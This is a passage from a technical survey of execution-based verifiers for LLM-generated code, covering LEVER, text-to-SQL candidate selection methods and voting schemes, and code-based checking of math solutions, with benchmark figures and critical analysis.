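| Codex | Spider | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Codex | GSM8K | 11.9 | 1.2 |
| InCoder | Spider | 12.9 | 5.6 |
| InCoder | GSM8K | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| CodeGen | Spider | 13.3 | 8.0 |
| CodeGen | GSM8K | 10.7 | 8.7 |

With Codex, LEVER's biggest gain was on GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 72.6% to 84.5%, but only about a tenth of that gain depended on showing the verifier the program's answer. The rest came from training on the text of the programs, using the generator's probabilities, and adding up the scores of programs with the same answer. That last step also requires running the code, and it apparently stayed in place when the results were removed from the verifier's input. On Spider the gain was smaller, but about two-thirds of it depended on showing the verifier the results.

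The losses with Codex were larger on WikiTableQuestions (6.6 points) and MBPP (5.6 points). Ni and colleagues attribute this to execution errors being more common in the samples for those two benchmarks. A similar explanation probably applies to the weaker generators, InCoder and CodeGen. In the training samples for GSM8K, 61.1% of Codex's programs were correct, compared with 2.2% of InCoder's and 4.9% of CodeGen's. Weaker generators make more gross mistakes, which are easy to detect when a program crashes or returns an absurd number. Codex's wrong programs more often return a believable number, which gives the verifier little evidence of the mistake.

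The shortage of correct programs may also limit what a verifier can learn. When only one program in 45 is right, a small verifier has few examples of correct programs to learn from, though it can still learn from the wrong ones to distrust a negative price. The comparison is also less clear because the verifiers differed. The main GSM8K results with Codex used RoBERTa-large, while those with InCoder and CodeGen used T5-base, which did about two points worse as a verifier of Codex's programs.

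This ablation removes the error messages and the returned values together, so it does not show which of them the verifier was using, but the baselines give a rough idea. On Spider, discarding failed queries before picking the most probable one raised accuracy by 7.5 points for InCoder and 6.5 for CodeGen. The verifiers lost 5.6 and 8.0 points without execution results, so much of that loss could come from no longer recognizing failures. On GSM8K, discarding failures raised accuracy by only 0.6 and 1.8 points, while the verifiers lost 6.3 and 8.7, so they must have been using the returned values themselves. Chen and colleagues found the same difference between the tasks a year later with prompted verifiers.

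### What the verifier can and cannot tell apart

Ni and colleagues also examined what they call calibration. They ranked the candidates by score, discarded progressively more from the bottom, and measured what share of the remainder was correct. (In the stricter sense, a verifier is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the candidates it scores at 0.8 are correct.) The verifiers generally did better than the generator on this test, especially at ranking obviously wrong programs near the bottom. But they did poorly among the highest-ranked programs on three of the four benchmarks, where the generator's probability was usually more reliable.

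This is probably because the top-ranked programs look alike and return similar results, so a small model has little to distinguish them by. It also explains why multiplying the two probabilities works. The verifier rules out programs whose results make no sense, and the generator's probability then helps rank the plausible ones. The product gave the best ordering on all four benchmarks. On GSM8K, it worked well even at the top of the ranking, where each probability did poorly on its own.

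When LEVER corrected the generator's first choice, it was often because the results differed in an obvious way, such as one program failing or returning a different type of value. When LEVER didn't find a correct program, the most common reason was that none of the samples was correct. The next most common reason was that the wrong result had the same type and range as the right one, which is the main weakness of the verifier itself.

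In one such failure, LEVER ranked a wrong query above the correct one for a question about which county comes first when a table ranks counties by median family income. The correct query sorts from highest to lowest and returns Sanders. The wrong one omits `desc`, so it sorts from lowest to highest and returns Jefferson. Both results are single county names, so a verifier without the income figures can find the mistake only in the query.

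Larger verifiers make the same kind of mistake. *R³-SQL* (Han, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a BIRD question about how many non-carcinogenic molecules contain chlorine. The correct query counts molecules and returns 71, while two wrong queries count chlorine atoms and return 201. A 32-billion-parameter verifier gave one of the wrong queries its highest score and the other its lowest. The two wrong queries do the same thing in different words, so the verifier's scores depended on the wording as well as the result.

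### When adding up scores goes wrong

Adding up scores by result should reduce this sensitivity to wording, because every query that returns 201 then shares one score. On GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, removing this step lowered accuracy from 11.9% to 10.6% with InCoder and from 22.1% to 18.3% with CodeGen. On Spider, removing it raised accuracy by 0.6 points with both generators, but that is only about six of 1,032 questions, so the step probably did not help with SQL.

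Ni and colleagues suggest two reasons. Python allows more ways of writing the same program, so there is more to gain from combining their scores. Wrong SQL queries are also more likely to return the same trivial result, such as 0 or an empty table. In a hypothetical example, five queries each filter on a different misspelled value, and all return 0. If each has a generation probability of 0.10 and a verification probability of 0.4, each product is 0.04 and the group scores 0.20. A single correct query with probabilities of 0.25 and 0.7 scores 0.175, so it loses even though both its probabilities are higher than those of any wrong query.

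The second reason seems more important for the weaker generators. Over 94% of the queries they sampled for Spider were distinct, nearly as high a share as among their GSM8K programs, so there were plenty of different wordings to combine. Similarly, majority voting among programs that ran beat picking the most probable one on GSM8K but did worse on Spider with both generators.

In mathematics, wrong programs have no common default result like SQL's empty table, so their answers are more likely to differ. If several programs are based on the same misreading of a problem, their scores will still add up, as they do in SQL.

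Han and colleagues tried scoring each group by the average of its members' scores, but this did worse than picking the highest-scoring query without any grouping (71.90% against 73.14% on BIRD, with 32 candidates per question). A correct but badly worded query lowers its group's average, whereas it can only add to the sum that LEVER uses. Their final system multiplies the size of a group by 1/r, where r is the rank of its best member, so one high-ranking query can raise the whole group's score. The system relies first on a second trained model, which compares queries from different groups side by side, and uses this product mainly to break ties.

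In the chlorine example, adding up scores would probably not have helped, because the wrong answer came from the top-scoring query and from more queries overall. The side-by-side comparison ranked 71 first. Han and colleagues also found that every candidate returned nothing for 22 of BIRD's 1,534 development questions. This outcome is therefore rare with a strong generator, but the count doesn't show how often several empty results outvote a correct one.

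### How much training it takes, and whether it transfers

Even with only 250 training questions, LEVER's verifiers improved on the generators by 1.7 to 10.0 points, depending on the dataset and model. On Spider, Ni and colleagues also trained a generator on the same examples for comparison. With 500 questions, InCoder or CodeGen with a T5-base verifier was about 7 points more accurate than a 3-billion-parameter T5 trained to write queries, which suggests that judging a query is easier to learn than writing one.

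More training data helped most when the generator was weak. Shrinking the Spider training set lowered scores by 3.2 points with Codex, 5.3 with CodeGen and 6.9 with InCoder. Varying the number of programs sampled per training question changed scores by less than a point. Sampling fewer programs at test time had a larger effect, because a smaller batch is less likely to include a correct program. Going from 50 candidates to 10 lowered scores by 1.8 points on Spider and 5.2 on WikiTableQuestions.

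A verifier trained on one generator's programs sometimes works on another's. On Spider, training on InCoder's queries and testing on Codex's gave 81.7%, almost the same as training on Codex's own (82.0%). On GSM8K, however, a verifier trained on InCoder's programs scored only 70.0% on Codex's, compared with 72.1% for error pruning and 83.7% for a verifier trained on Codex's own programs. Only about 2% of InCoder's GSM8K programs were correct, and its mistakes were probably cruder than Codex's. Replacing a generator with a much better one will therefore probably require retraining the verifier.

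### What later verifiers kept and dropped

The closest successor to LEVER is Contextual-SQL, a system from Contextual AI that led the BIRD leaderboard in February 2025. *Open-Sourcing the Best Local Text-to-SQL System* (Agrawal and Nguyen) describes its verifier, which, like LEVER's, learns from execution labels and takes the query's output as part of its input. The verifier has 32 billion parameters, so unlike LEVER's, it is not small compared with the generator.

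Agrawal and Nguyen also changed the training examples. For each question, they trained the verifier to pick out one correct query from among 15 wrong ones, namely those to which the generator had assigned the highest probabilities. This concentrates the training on believable mistakes, which were LEVER's weak point. At test time, the system discards failed queries before they reach the verifier.

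Contextual-SQL's final score is a weighted average of the generator's log-probability and the verifier's score, with a weight of 0.4 on the verifier. It does not add up the scores of queries that return the same result. Accuracy on BIRD's development set was 70% with the verifier alone and about 73% with the combined score. However, the generator seems to have changed between those two figures, from Gemini 1.5 Flash to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, because commercial models' probabilities are generally unavailable. Agrawal and Nguyen also chose the weight using part of the development set, so combining the scores may have contributed less than the three-point difference suggests.

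Other systems leave the generator's probability out. *Agentar-Scale-SQL* (2025) groups queries that return identical results, takes one query from each group and compares every pair. A trained selector uses the question, the schema and the execution results to pick the better query in each pair. The query with the most wins is the answer, regardless of its group's size. *JudgeSQL* (2025) also compares queries only across groups, which saves many comparisons, but it gives larger groups more weight.

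Some evidence suggests that the generator's probability has become less useful as verifiers have improved. In Richardson's tests on BIRD, the generator's log-probability had an AUROC of 0.669, lower than any of the three language-model verifiers, even though none of the verifiers was given execution results. LEVER's verifier was about 200 times smaller than its generator, so the generator's probability likely contained a lot of information that the verifier had missed. That probability adds less when the verifier is as capable as the generator.

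Labelling by execution is the part of LEVER that has lasted best. Even verifiers that don't take execution results as input are often trained on labels made this way. *TraceSQL* (2026) describes one that estimates whether a query is correct from 67 numerical features derived from the question, the database context and the query. Tritto, Farano and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Verification for Text-to-SQL via Outcome Reward Models*, also trained on execution labels and got slightly better accuracy when they left the results out of the input.

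These labels are easy to obtain, but each one applies to a whole query and does not identify which clause is wrong. *CAPER* (2026) compares a verifier trained on such labels with one trained to score each clause, using eight candidates per question from four commercial generators. The clause-level verifier beat majority voting by 0.7 to 1.6 points. The verifier trained on whole-query labels was less stable and often did no better than majority voting.

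## Choosing among SQL queries that all run

Queries from current generators rarely fail to run. In *SIRIUS-SQL*, Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 32 queries for each of the 1,534 questions in BIRD's development set, about 49,000 in all. When they switched off a filter that catches malformed queries before execution, only 92 runtime errors reached the next stage. A verifier in such a system has to choose among queries that nearly all return a result. Systems from 2025 and 2026 still run their candidates, but they use the results mainly to label training data and to see which candidates agree.

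### A verifier trained on queries that run

Tritto and colleagues compared several ways of choosing from the same 32 candidate queries for each question, so differences between the methods can't come from the quality of the candidates. OmniSQL-7B, an open model trained for text-to-SQL, wrote the candidates. The verifier is an outcome reward model, which they trained to give each complete query a single score, using a procedure they call GradeSQL.

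For the training data, OmniSQL generated 32 queries for each of 9,411 BIRD training questions. Tritto and colleagues labeled these queries by execution, as in LEVER, but discarded those that raised errors, because errors are easy to detect without a verifier. Of the 82,640 labeled queries, 59% were correct. For the main experiments, they reduced the set to 30,686 queries, with equal numbers of correct and wrong queries for each question. This reduction changed accuracy on BIRD by less than a percentage point for all seven models they tried as verifiers.

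The best of the seven was a second copy of OmniSQL-7B, fine-tuned to answer "Is the SQL correct?" with one word. It receives the schema, the question and the query, and its score is the probability it assigns to "Yes". Its training labels come from executing queries, but it scores a query without using its execution result.

The table compares this verifier with majority voting and an execution rule, neither of which needs training. The execution rule scores a query 0 if it fails, 0.5 if it returns no rows and 1 if it returns any rows. It then picks at random among the highest-scoring queries. Accuracies are in percent.

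| Method | BIRD dev | Gap closed | Spider dev | Gap closed | Spider test | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single query | 63.89 | – | 82.40 | – | 84.02 | – |
| Execution rule | 66.04 | 13% | 82.79 | 4% | 85.14 | 12% |
| Majority voting | 66.95 | 18% | 83.75 | 15% | 85.47 | 16% |
| Trained verifier | 68.90 | 30% | 84.53 | 23% | 87.47 | 37% |
| Pass@32 (ceiling) | 80.57 | 100% | 91.68 | 100% | 93.29 | 100% |

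The share of the gap closed is (accuracy − single-query accuracy) / (pass@32 − single-query accuracy). For about 256 BIRD questions, the first query was wrong but at least one of the other 31 was right. The execution rule gets a net 33 more questions right than the first query alone, majority voting 47 and the trained verifier 77. The verifier still chose a wrong query for about 179 questions where a correct one was available.

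Even a good verifier probably couldn't get all of those 179 questions right. With 32 attempts, a wrong query sometimes returns the right rows by luck, and pass@32 then counts the question as solvable. If the reference query is wrong, a verifier can also be marked wrong for choosing the right answer.

Tritto and colleagues report improvements of up to 4.33% on BIRD and 2.10% on Spider, but these are relative increases over the execution rule, the weaker of the two untrained methods. The absolute increases are 2.86 and 1.74 percentage points. The verifier beats majority voting by 1.95 points on BIRD and 0.78 on Spider's development set. The gain on Spider's development set amounts to eight questions and is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the gains on BIRD and on Spider's larger test set are.

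They also conclude that the verifier helps most with challenging queries. With 32 candidates, however, its lead over majority voting on BIRD was largest on moderate questions, at 3.2 points, compared with 2.1 on challenging questions and 1.3 on simple ones. BIRD has so few challenging questions that the 2.1-point lead amounts to three of them.

### More candidates widen the gap

Sampling more queries raises the ceiling much faster than it raises the verifier's accuracy. These are the figures for BIRD, again in percent.

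| Candidates | Majority voting | Trained verifier | Pass@N | Gap closed by verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64.41 | 66.04 | 68.84 | 43% |
| 8 | 66.95 | 68.51 | 76.14 | 38% |
| 16 | 66.95 | 68.77 | 78.49 | 33% |
| 32 | 66.95 | 68.90 | 80.57 | 30% |

Going from 8 to 32 candidates adds 4.4 points to the ceiling but only 0.4 to the verifier's accuracy. On BIRD, the verifier falls further below the ceiling as the number of candidates grows, from 2.8 points with two candidates to 11.7 with 32, although Tritto and colleagues write that it comes closer. The verifier does keep improving slightly after majority voting has stopped. Eight candidates give most of the benefit, which matters when each sample costs money.

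Increasing the verifier's size from 14 billion to 32 billion parameters lowered accuracy on BIRD from 69.23% to 68.19%. The training method mattered more than size. When Tritto and colleagues added a separate classification layer instead of training the model to produce the word "Yes" or "No", accuracy fell to 66.95%, the same as majority voting.

The verifier still helped with larger generators from the same family. The 7-billion-parameter verifier reached 69.30% accuracy when choosing among queries from OmniSQL-32B, compared with 64.02% for a single query from that generator and 63.95% for majority voting.

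### Whether to show the verifier the result

In a separate experiment on BIRD, Tritto and colleagues varied the verifier's prompt, this time using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the verifier. The "SQL-only" prompt gave 68.19% and the "Data + SQL" prompt gave 67.73%. An earlier version of the paper, *GradeSQL* (Tritto, Farano and colleagues, 2025), defines "Data" as the result set that the query returned. All the prompts in its appendix contain the schema and the question.

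Adding the query's result lowered accuracy slightly, by seven questions out of 1,534 on a single random seed. The same verifier's accuracy changed by almost as much, 0.39 points, when Tritto and colleagues adjusted the balance of correct and wrong queries in its training data. A fourth prompt, with the query, the result and longer instructions, scored 66.72%. The plain prompt with the same information scored a full point higher, so the wording affected accuracy more than the result did.

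This is weak evidence that execution results harm a verifier, but fairly good evidence that they did not help this one much. LEVER's verifier did benefit from them on Spider, probably in part because its inputs included error messages, which immediately identify a wrong query. Tritto and colleagues removed every failed query from the training data, so their verifier could learn only from tables of plausible values.

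A verifier given the execution result but not the query still reached 66.75%, about as good as majority voting and better than the execution rule. It could apparently recognize some wrong answers from the returned rows, but the query text seems to reveal most of the same mistakes and others.

Other systems still include execution results. The selector in *R³-SQL* compares two queries side by side, receives the result of each, and writes out its reasoning before choosing. Having both results may help more than having one, because any difference between them points to the part of the queries that matters. The GradeSQL experiment can't test this because its verifier scores each query separately.

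### When voting works

Majority voting succeeds only when the correct result is more common than any single wrong one, so it can fail even when the batch contains a correct query. Luo and colleagues sampled 16 queries per BIRD question from each of two models trained for text-to-SQL. XiYanSQL-32B wrote at least one correct query for 78.6% of questions, slightly more than the 76.4% for their own model, SIRIUS-32B. But all 16 queries were correct for only 45.2% of questions with XiYanSQL-32B, compared with 65.0% with SIRIUS-32B. When they combined each model with the same second generator, the batches that included XiYanSQL-32B contained a correct query for slightly more questions (83.25% against 82.66%), but majority voting was less accurate on them (72.69% against 74.12%).

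Luo and colleagues attribute this to training SIRIUS-32B with reinforcement learning that rewarded queries for returning the right result. The model learned to write the same correct answer in many ways. Training on execution results can therefore make voting more effective without changing the voting method.

Voting can also lower accuracy. In an experiment on about 500 questions in *RubikSQL-HB* (2026), taking the first candidate gave the right answer 71.2% of the time, and voting on execution results 70.4%. At least one candidate was correct for 79.0% of the questions. If most candidates for a question share the same misreading, their wrong result wins the vote even when another candidate is correct.

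Exact matching wastes some evidence too. If two queries return the same customers but one adds a column, a standard vote treats them as disagreeing completely. Borchmann and Wydmuch's *Query and Conquer*, from 2025, instead selects queries by how similar their results are. Luo and colleagues use a version that works cell by cell:

S(c) = (1/|T(c)|) Σ f(t), summed over the cells t in T(c)

Here T(c) is the set of cells in the result of candidate c, each identified by its row, column and value, and f(t) is the number of candidates whose results contain cell t. Null cells add nothing to the sum. For example, if a query returns one cell that appears in ten candidates' results and another that appears only in its own, its score is (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5. In an exact vote, it would get only its own vote.

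Partial credit of this kind should matter most when results are large tables and least when they are single numbers. In practice, the voting rule made little difference when Luo and colleagues tested three rules on the same candidates. All three scored between 74.90% and 75.03%.

*Pi-SQL* (2025) has the model also answer the question with a Python program, runs the program, and uses its output to choose among the SQL queries. On BIRD, this beat majority voting among the SQL queries at every level of difficulty, probably because a model makes different coding mistakes in the two languages. Agreement between Python and SQL is then better evidence that a query is correct than agreement among 16 similar queries. The method can't help if the model misunderstands the question, because both programs will then answer the wrong question.

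### Adding a judge to the vote

Majority voting selects a query by how many candidates agree, without considering the wording of the question. A verifier that only reads queries doesn't use this agreement. *XiYan-SQL* (2025) reports that accuracy on BIRD dropped significantly when majority voting replaced its trained selector. Luo and colleagues tried to get the benefits of both voting and a verifier with three steps.

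They first compute the cell-by-cell agreement score for every candidate that ran. Then, as in Agentar-Scale-SQL, they group the candidates with identical results, take one query from each group, and have a language model compare every pair. The model judges each pair twice, once in each order, to cancel any preference for the query that comes first. They add each group's wins minus its losses to the agreement score.

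The last step is a tie-break called a confidence gate. It applies only if the top two candidates are tied on the combined score, the judge's score and a further measure of agreement. For each tied candidate, the system counts how many different combinations of generator and prompt produced a query with the same structure. It switches to another candidate only if more combinations support it. This step needs no further calls to a language model.

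With candidates from SIRIUS-32B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the results on BIRD were as follows.

| Selector | Accuracy (%) | Questions compared with majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 75.03 | – |
| Judge alone | 74.32 | −11 |
| Agreement plus judge | 75.68 | +10 |
| Agreement plus judge, with tie-break | 75.88 | +13 |

The judge on its own did worse than voting but improved on it when combined with the agreement score, so the two must make partly different mistakes. Still, 13 questions is a small gain for such a complex method. The gain was even smaller with other generators, where the full selector's advantage over majority voting ranged from −0.13 to 0.70 points across six sets of candidates. The ceiling in these experiments was mostly above 80%, so the selector still missed most of the correct candidates that voting had missed.

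Comparing every pair also takes many model calls. Ten distinct results make 45 pairs, or 90 calls if each pair is judged in both orders. *OpenSQL* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a knockout tournament, which needs only nine comparisons for ten candidates. For each pair, its selector analyzes the clauses, compares what the two queries mean and eliminates one, so a single wrong comparison can remove the correct query for good. The complete system reached 70.0% on BIRD's development set with an open 32-billion-parameter model.

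### Repairing suspicious results before the vote

SIRIUS-SQL also uses execution results to repair candidate queries before selection. If a query raises an error, the system sends it back to a language model with the error message. If a query times out, the model rewrites it as a more efficient equivalent. If a query returns an empty result, the system first tries fixed corrections, then asks a language model to diagnose the problem. The system reruns every repaired query before including it in the vote.

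With majority voting as the selector throughout, this process raised accuracy from 74.32% to 75.03%, a gain of 11 questions. Dropping the failed queries instead of repairing them gave 74.77%, so much of the gain came from removing bad candidates, and the repairs added about four correct answers. A general-purpose corrector that saw the failed query but not what had gone wrong did no better than dropping failures. Luo and colleagues think it produced queries that ran but were wrong, and that these outvoted correct ones.

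*EVOSQL* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a system that keeps suspicious candidates but limits their scores. A language model called the critic reads the question, schema, query and execution record, then rates qualities such as logical correctness and completeness. The average of these ratings becomes the query's confidence score. But the system sets the score to −1 if the query is invalid and 0 if it returns nothing, however highly the critic rated it.

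EvoSQL then combines confidence with agreement:

U = γ^(t − t′) · confidence + λ · log(1 + N)

The current round is t, and t′ is the latest round in which the query appeared, so a γ below 1 gives older queries less weight. N is the number of candidates that returned the same result and have a confidence score above a threshold, and λ sets how much agreement counts. Because of the logarithm, each additional candidate adds less than the one before. Before multiplying by λ, the agreement term is 0.69 for one confident candidate, 1.39 for three and 2.77 for fifteen.

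This design avoids a problem in LEVER, where several wrong queries that all returned nothing could win by having their scores added together. As long as the threshold is above zero, empty results never count toward N. However, a correct query whose answer is truly empty will lose to almost any query that returns rows.

After each round, the generator uses some high-scoring queries and the critic's comments to write new candidates. This continues for up to three rounds. The table shows percentage accuracy on BIRD's development set for four small generators. Coder-3B and Coder-7B are versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, and SQL-R1 is a model trained on SQL with execution rewards.

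| Generator | Majority of 16 | EvoSQL, first round | EvoSQL, final | Final without critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder-3B | 51.24 | 55.28 | 60.43 | 54.30 |
| Coder-7B | 61.60 | 63.75 | 63.04 | 60.10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.19 | 66.82 | 66.56 | 66.43 |
| SQL-R1 | 65.65 | 66.62 | 67.14 | 64.15 |

The first-round figures are the best measure of selection, because the generator has not yet revised anything. They are 1.0 to 4.0 points above majority voting. On Spider's development set, however, the first-round choice was 1.1 to 2.4 points below majority voting for all four generators, and EvoSQL beat majority voting only after revision. A small critic may do more harm on easier questions, where most candidates already agree on the right answer.

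Three rounds of 16 would give EvoSQL up to 48 queries to choose from, so its final figures reflect new candidates as well as better selection. Revision helped Coder-3B a great deal on BIRD but barely helped the other models. The version without a critic, which revised queries using only execution feedback, did worse than simple voting for Coder-7B and SQL-R1. Execution feedback gives the generator little new information when the queries already run.

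### Finding the faulty clause

Whole-query labels don't identify the faulty clause, so *CAPER* trains a process reward model. This verifier scores each SQL clause in a candidate, such as the one that selects columns or the one that filters rows, instead of the candidate as a whole.

CAPER derives the clause labels automatically in two ways. For a wrong query, it finds the first clause that differs from the reference query and substitutes the reference's version. For example, if a query counts `nationality` where the reference counts `DISTINCT nationality`, CAPER marks the reference's `SELECT` clause as the better one. For a correct query, it damages one part and keeps the damaged version only if the result changes. The two methods produced more than 90,000 pairs of better and worse clauses.

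The first method needs a full reference query, whereas LEVER needed only the right answer. The method may also label a correct clause as the mistake because it is written differently from the reference, since CAPER keeps a substitution if the repaired query runs, even if it returns the wrong result.

The clause-level verifier beat majority voting on BIRD, Spider's test set and Spider's development set. Some of the training data came from Spider's development set, so the gains on the other two are more trustworthy.

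A second test measured how often each verifier identified the faulty clause in wrong queries held out from training. The clause-level verifier was right 84.5% of the time, while the verifier trained on whole-query labels was right 25.9% of the time, the same as random guessing. But the clause-level verifier's starting model, Qwen3.5-9B, had already scored 82.8% before this training, with only a prompt, so the whole-query verifier's low score may be due more to its narrow training task than to a lack of ability.

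The whole-query verifier in CAPER did not reliably beat majority voting. This also conflicts with GradeSQL, where a similar verifier clearly did so on BIRD. One possible reason is that GradeSQL's verifier judged queries from the same model that had written its training examples, while CAPER's verifiers judged queries from commercial models whose output they had not trained on.

### Judges that can do more than choose

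The verifiers above receive a fixed set of queries and, at most, their results. *RubikSQL-HB* tests a judge that can also use tools and revise the SQL. When the judge could only choose among candidates, accuracy was 71.6%, barely above the 71.2% from taking the first candidate. Allowing either tools or revision raised accuracy to about 74%, and allowing both raised it to 74.6%. Adding a review of risky cases raised it to 75.2%.

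By the same calculation as before, the judge that could only choose closed 5% of the gap between the first candidate and the 79.0% ceiling, and the full system closed 51%. The second figure measures more than selection, since a judge that rewrites queries can produce a correct one that was not in the batch. The difference between 71.6% and 74.6% is also only 15 of the 500 questions. Even so, the gain was larger than most of those from adding a judge to a vote. This suggests that a verifier may benefit more from running its own queries on the database than from reading the output of queries that other models wrote.

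*R³-SQL* lets its system reject the whole batch of candidates instead of choosing from it. A language model judges from the queries and a few rows of each result whether at least one query is likely to be correct. If not, the system samples again. This targets questions for which every candidate is wrong, so no selector can help. They made up about a fifth of BIRD's development set even with 32 queries per question from OmniSQL-7B.

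### Current text-to-SQL standings

Gemini-SQL2, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 80.04% and led the BIRD standings that The Decoder reported in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-xhigh scored about 72.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 70.9%.

We can learn little about verifiers from these rankings, which appear to come from BIRD's track for single trained models. Google Cloud explained when it entered an earlier system that this track excludes systems with several parallel models or re-rankers. Systems that select among candidates are easier to compare on the development set. Luo and colleagues list 73.01% for CHASE-SQL, 73.34% for XiYan-SQL, 74.90% for Agentar-Scale-SQL and 75.88% for their own system. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68.06% in their tests when it wrote a single query. The development and test sets contain different questions, so a development score of 75.88% and a test score of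 80.04% don't show which system is better.

Different papers can report very different scores for the same model on the same questions. With one query per question on BIRD's development set, GradeSQL reports 64.41% for OmniSQL-7B, close to the 63.90% its developers reported, but CAPER reports 36.83%. The difference is probably due to the prompt or the way the evaluation extracted the SQL, and it is more than five times the gain of any trained verifier over a single query in GradeSQL.

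## Checking mathematical solutions by running code

Language models usually write mathematical solutions in prose, which a Python interpreter can't run. The verifier therefore has to write its own code to check them, such as a program that solves the same equation or tries every case. This adds a source of error, because a bug can make the verifier reject a correct solution, and a program that repeats a solution's misreading of the problem will confirm a wrong answer.

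### Asking the model to check its own answer

The simplest approach is to prompt the model to check its own answer with code. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) did this in *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter with Code-Based Self-Verification*, using a version of GPT-4 that could write Python, run it and read the output as it worked. The check could return true, false or uncertain. If it returned false, the model revised its solution and usually checked again. Otherwise, the model gave its answer.

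On MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems, checking solutions by running code raised accuracy from 69.7% to 73.5%. When the prompt asked for a check in prose instead, accuracy was 69.3%, so rereading the solution did not help. The gain from running code was largest in number theory (77.2% to 85.6%), where a short program can often test an answer directly, and smallest in prealgebra (86.3% to 86.5%) and geometry (53.4% to 54.0%).

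These gains combine two abilities, recognizing a wrong answer and replacing it with a right one. Zhou and colleagues also used the verdicts to choose among several solutions, with a weighted vote:

Score(a) = w_T · n_T(a) + w_U · n_U(a) + w_F · n_F(a)

Here n_T(a), n_U(a) and n_F(a) are the numbers of solutions that reach answer a with a verdict of true, uncertain and false, and the w terms are the weights. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.2, an answer with two "true" solutions scores 2 and beats an answer with four "false" solutions, which scores 0.8. In an unweighted vote, the second answer would win.

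With 16 solutions per problem, the weighted vote reached 84.3%, and it beat plain voting at every number of solutions tested. Plain voting also improves with more solutions, so the verdicts account for only part of the rise from 73.5%. About 96% of the answers the model marked true were correct.

### Translating a solution into a program

A year later, *Not All Votes Count!* (Toh, Ghosal and Poria, 2024) separated checking from solving. Its method, PROVE, samples 16 prose solutions and has a language model translate each one into a Python program. If the program's output differs from the answer in the prose, PROVE discards the solution. It then takes a majority vote among the rest, or among all 16 if none remain. In one example, a solution adds $4.20, $9.45 and $1.35 and gets $15.10. The translated program returns 15.00, so PROVE discards the solution.

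On GSM8K, 97.3% of correct solutions passed this test, but so did 33.9% of wrong ones. A faithful translation of a solution into code copies its plan, including any mistake in the plan, and corrects only the arithmetic. Toh and colleagues looked at 50 problems that a small Llama model got wrong both with PROVE and with plain voting. Calculation errors accounted for 20% of the failures under plain voting and none under PROVE. Misunderstandings of the problem accounted for 68% under plain voting and 82% under PROVE.

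PROVE's largest reported gain probably overstates what running code contributes. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 59.5%, but Phi-3-mini, which solves about 86% of GSM8K problems on its own, translated the solutions into programs. It may sometimes have written a correct program instead of copying a flawed plan, in which case the filter benefited from the stronger model's ability to solve the problem. When Phi-3-mini translated its own solutions, PROVE raised accuracy only from 92.2% to 93.1%. The same concern applies to the MATH results, for which GPT-4o wrote the programs.

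### A filter followed by a score

Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025), in *T1*, avoided relying on a stronger model at test time. They used one small model to write the solutions, write the checking code and score what was left. The largest of the three models they tried had about a billion parameters. T1 works in four steps:

1. The model writes up to 64 solutions to the problem.
2. For each solution, it writes four Python programs that each print True or False, depending on whether the solution is correct.
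3. The solution stays if at least one program prints True.
4. A reward model, trained from the same small model, scores the solutions that remain.

The selection rule is a product:

y* = argmax f(x, y) · r(x, y), over the candidates y₁, …, y_N

Here x is the problem, and r is the reward model's score. The filter f is 1 if it keeps the solution and 0 if it rejects it, so a rejected solution scores 0 whatever the value of r. This works like the executability check for SQL, except that f depends on code the verifier wrote. In the main experiments, T1 also adds up the scores of solutions with the same final answer, as LEVER does.

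Kang and colleagues tested two kinds of reward model. One is a process reward model, which scores each step of the solution and uses the last score. The other is a critic, which writes out its reasoning about the solution before answering "Yes" or "No". The training examples came from larger models. GPT-4o-mini supplied those for the checking code and the critic, and a 7-billion-parameter process reward model supplied those for the smaller process reward model.

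One example shows what the filter adds. The problem says that half of 3x − 9 is x + 37. The solution doubles 37, gets 374 instead of 74, and ends with x = 383. The critic goes through every step and approves them all. The checking program solves the equation with SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra, compares the result with 383 and prints False. (The right answer is 83.)

The filter also makes mistakes. For another problem, the solution correctly gives 3√3/4, but the checking program prints False. The program computes √(27/16) as a decimal and compares it with the exact expression, and SymPy's equality test treats the two as different. Requiring only one of four programs to print True gives a correct solution some protection against such bugs.

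### Why small models need the interpreter

To show that arithmetic is the weak point, Kang and colleagues gave Llama models equations to check that add and subtract between three and ten three-digit numbers. For each length, 500 equations were correct and 500 had a result off by at most 5%. When the models reasoned in prose, the 3-billion-parameter model stayed reliable as the equations grew longer, but the 1-billion-parameter model became much worse. Letting the smaller model write and run code removed most of that decline.

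They explain this as a problem of memory. Suppose a verifier has to judge whether a + b = c, where a and b range from 0 to M − 1 and c from 0 to 2M − 2. There are about 2M³ such equations, or two billion for numbers below 1,000. Drawing on an earlier theorem about memorization, they argue that a learner with close to the lowest possible error must satisfy

I(X; θ | P) = Ω(M³)

X is the training data, θ is the model's weights, and P is the distribution the data come from. I is the mutual information, which measures how much the weights reveal about the training data. According to the formula, the information a model has to store grows at least in proportion to M³. If a tool does the addition, the model needs to store none of this information, and I falls to 0.

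This argument is weaker than the experiment. It treats addition as a table of separate facts, but addition follows a rule that fits in a few lines of code, and a model that has learned to carry digits doesn't need the table. The figure of 0 also holds only if the model always uses the tool correctly. Kang and colleagues describe the analysis as a conceptual illustration in an idealized setting.

Their other theoretical result concerns selection. Let q be the probability that a verifier accepts a correct solution and p the probability that it rejects a wrong one. If half of all solutions are correct, the chance that best-of-N returns a correct one approaches

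q / (q + 1 − p)

as N grows. With q at 0.8, raising p from 0.7 to 0.9 raises this chance from 73% to 89%. Kang and colleagues prove that a higher p helps for any N of at least two, provided that q does not change.

In practice q does change, because the filter also rejects some correct solutions. On MATH solutions from Llama-3.2-1B, adding the filter raised the critic's accuracy as a judge from 80.9% to 87.0%. The reported precision and recall imply that the critic's acceptance rate fell from about 18% to 8% for wrong solutions and from 78% to 74% for correct ones. This trade is worthwhile when most candidates are wrong, as they were here.

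### What the filter adds to the final answer

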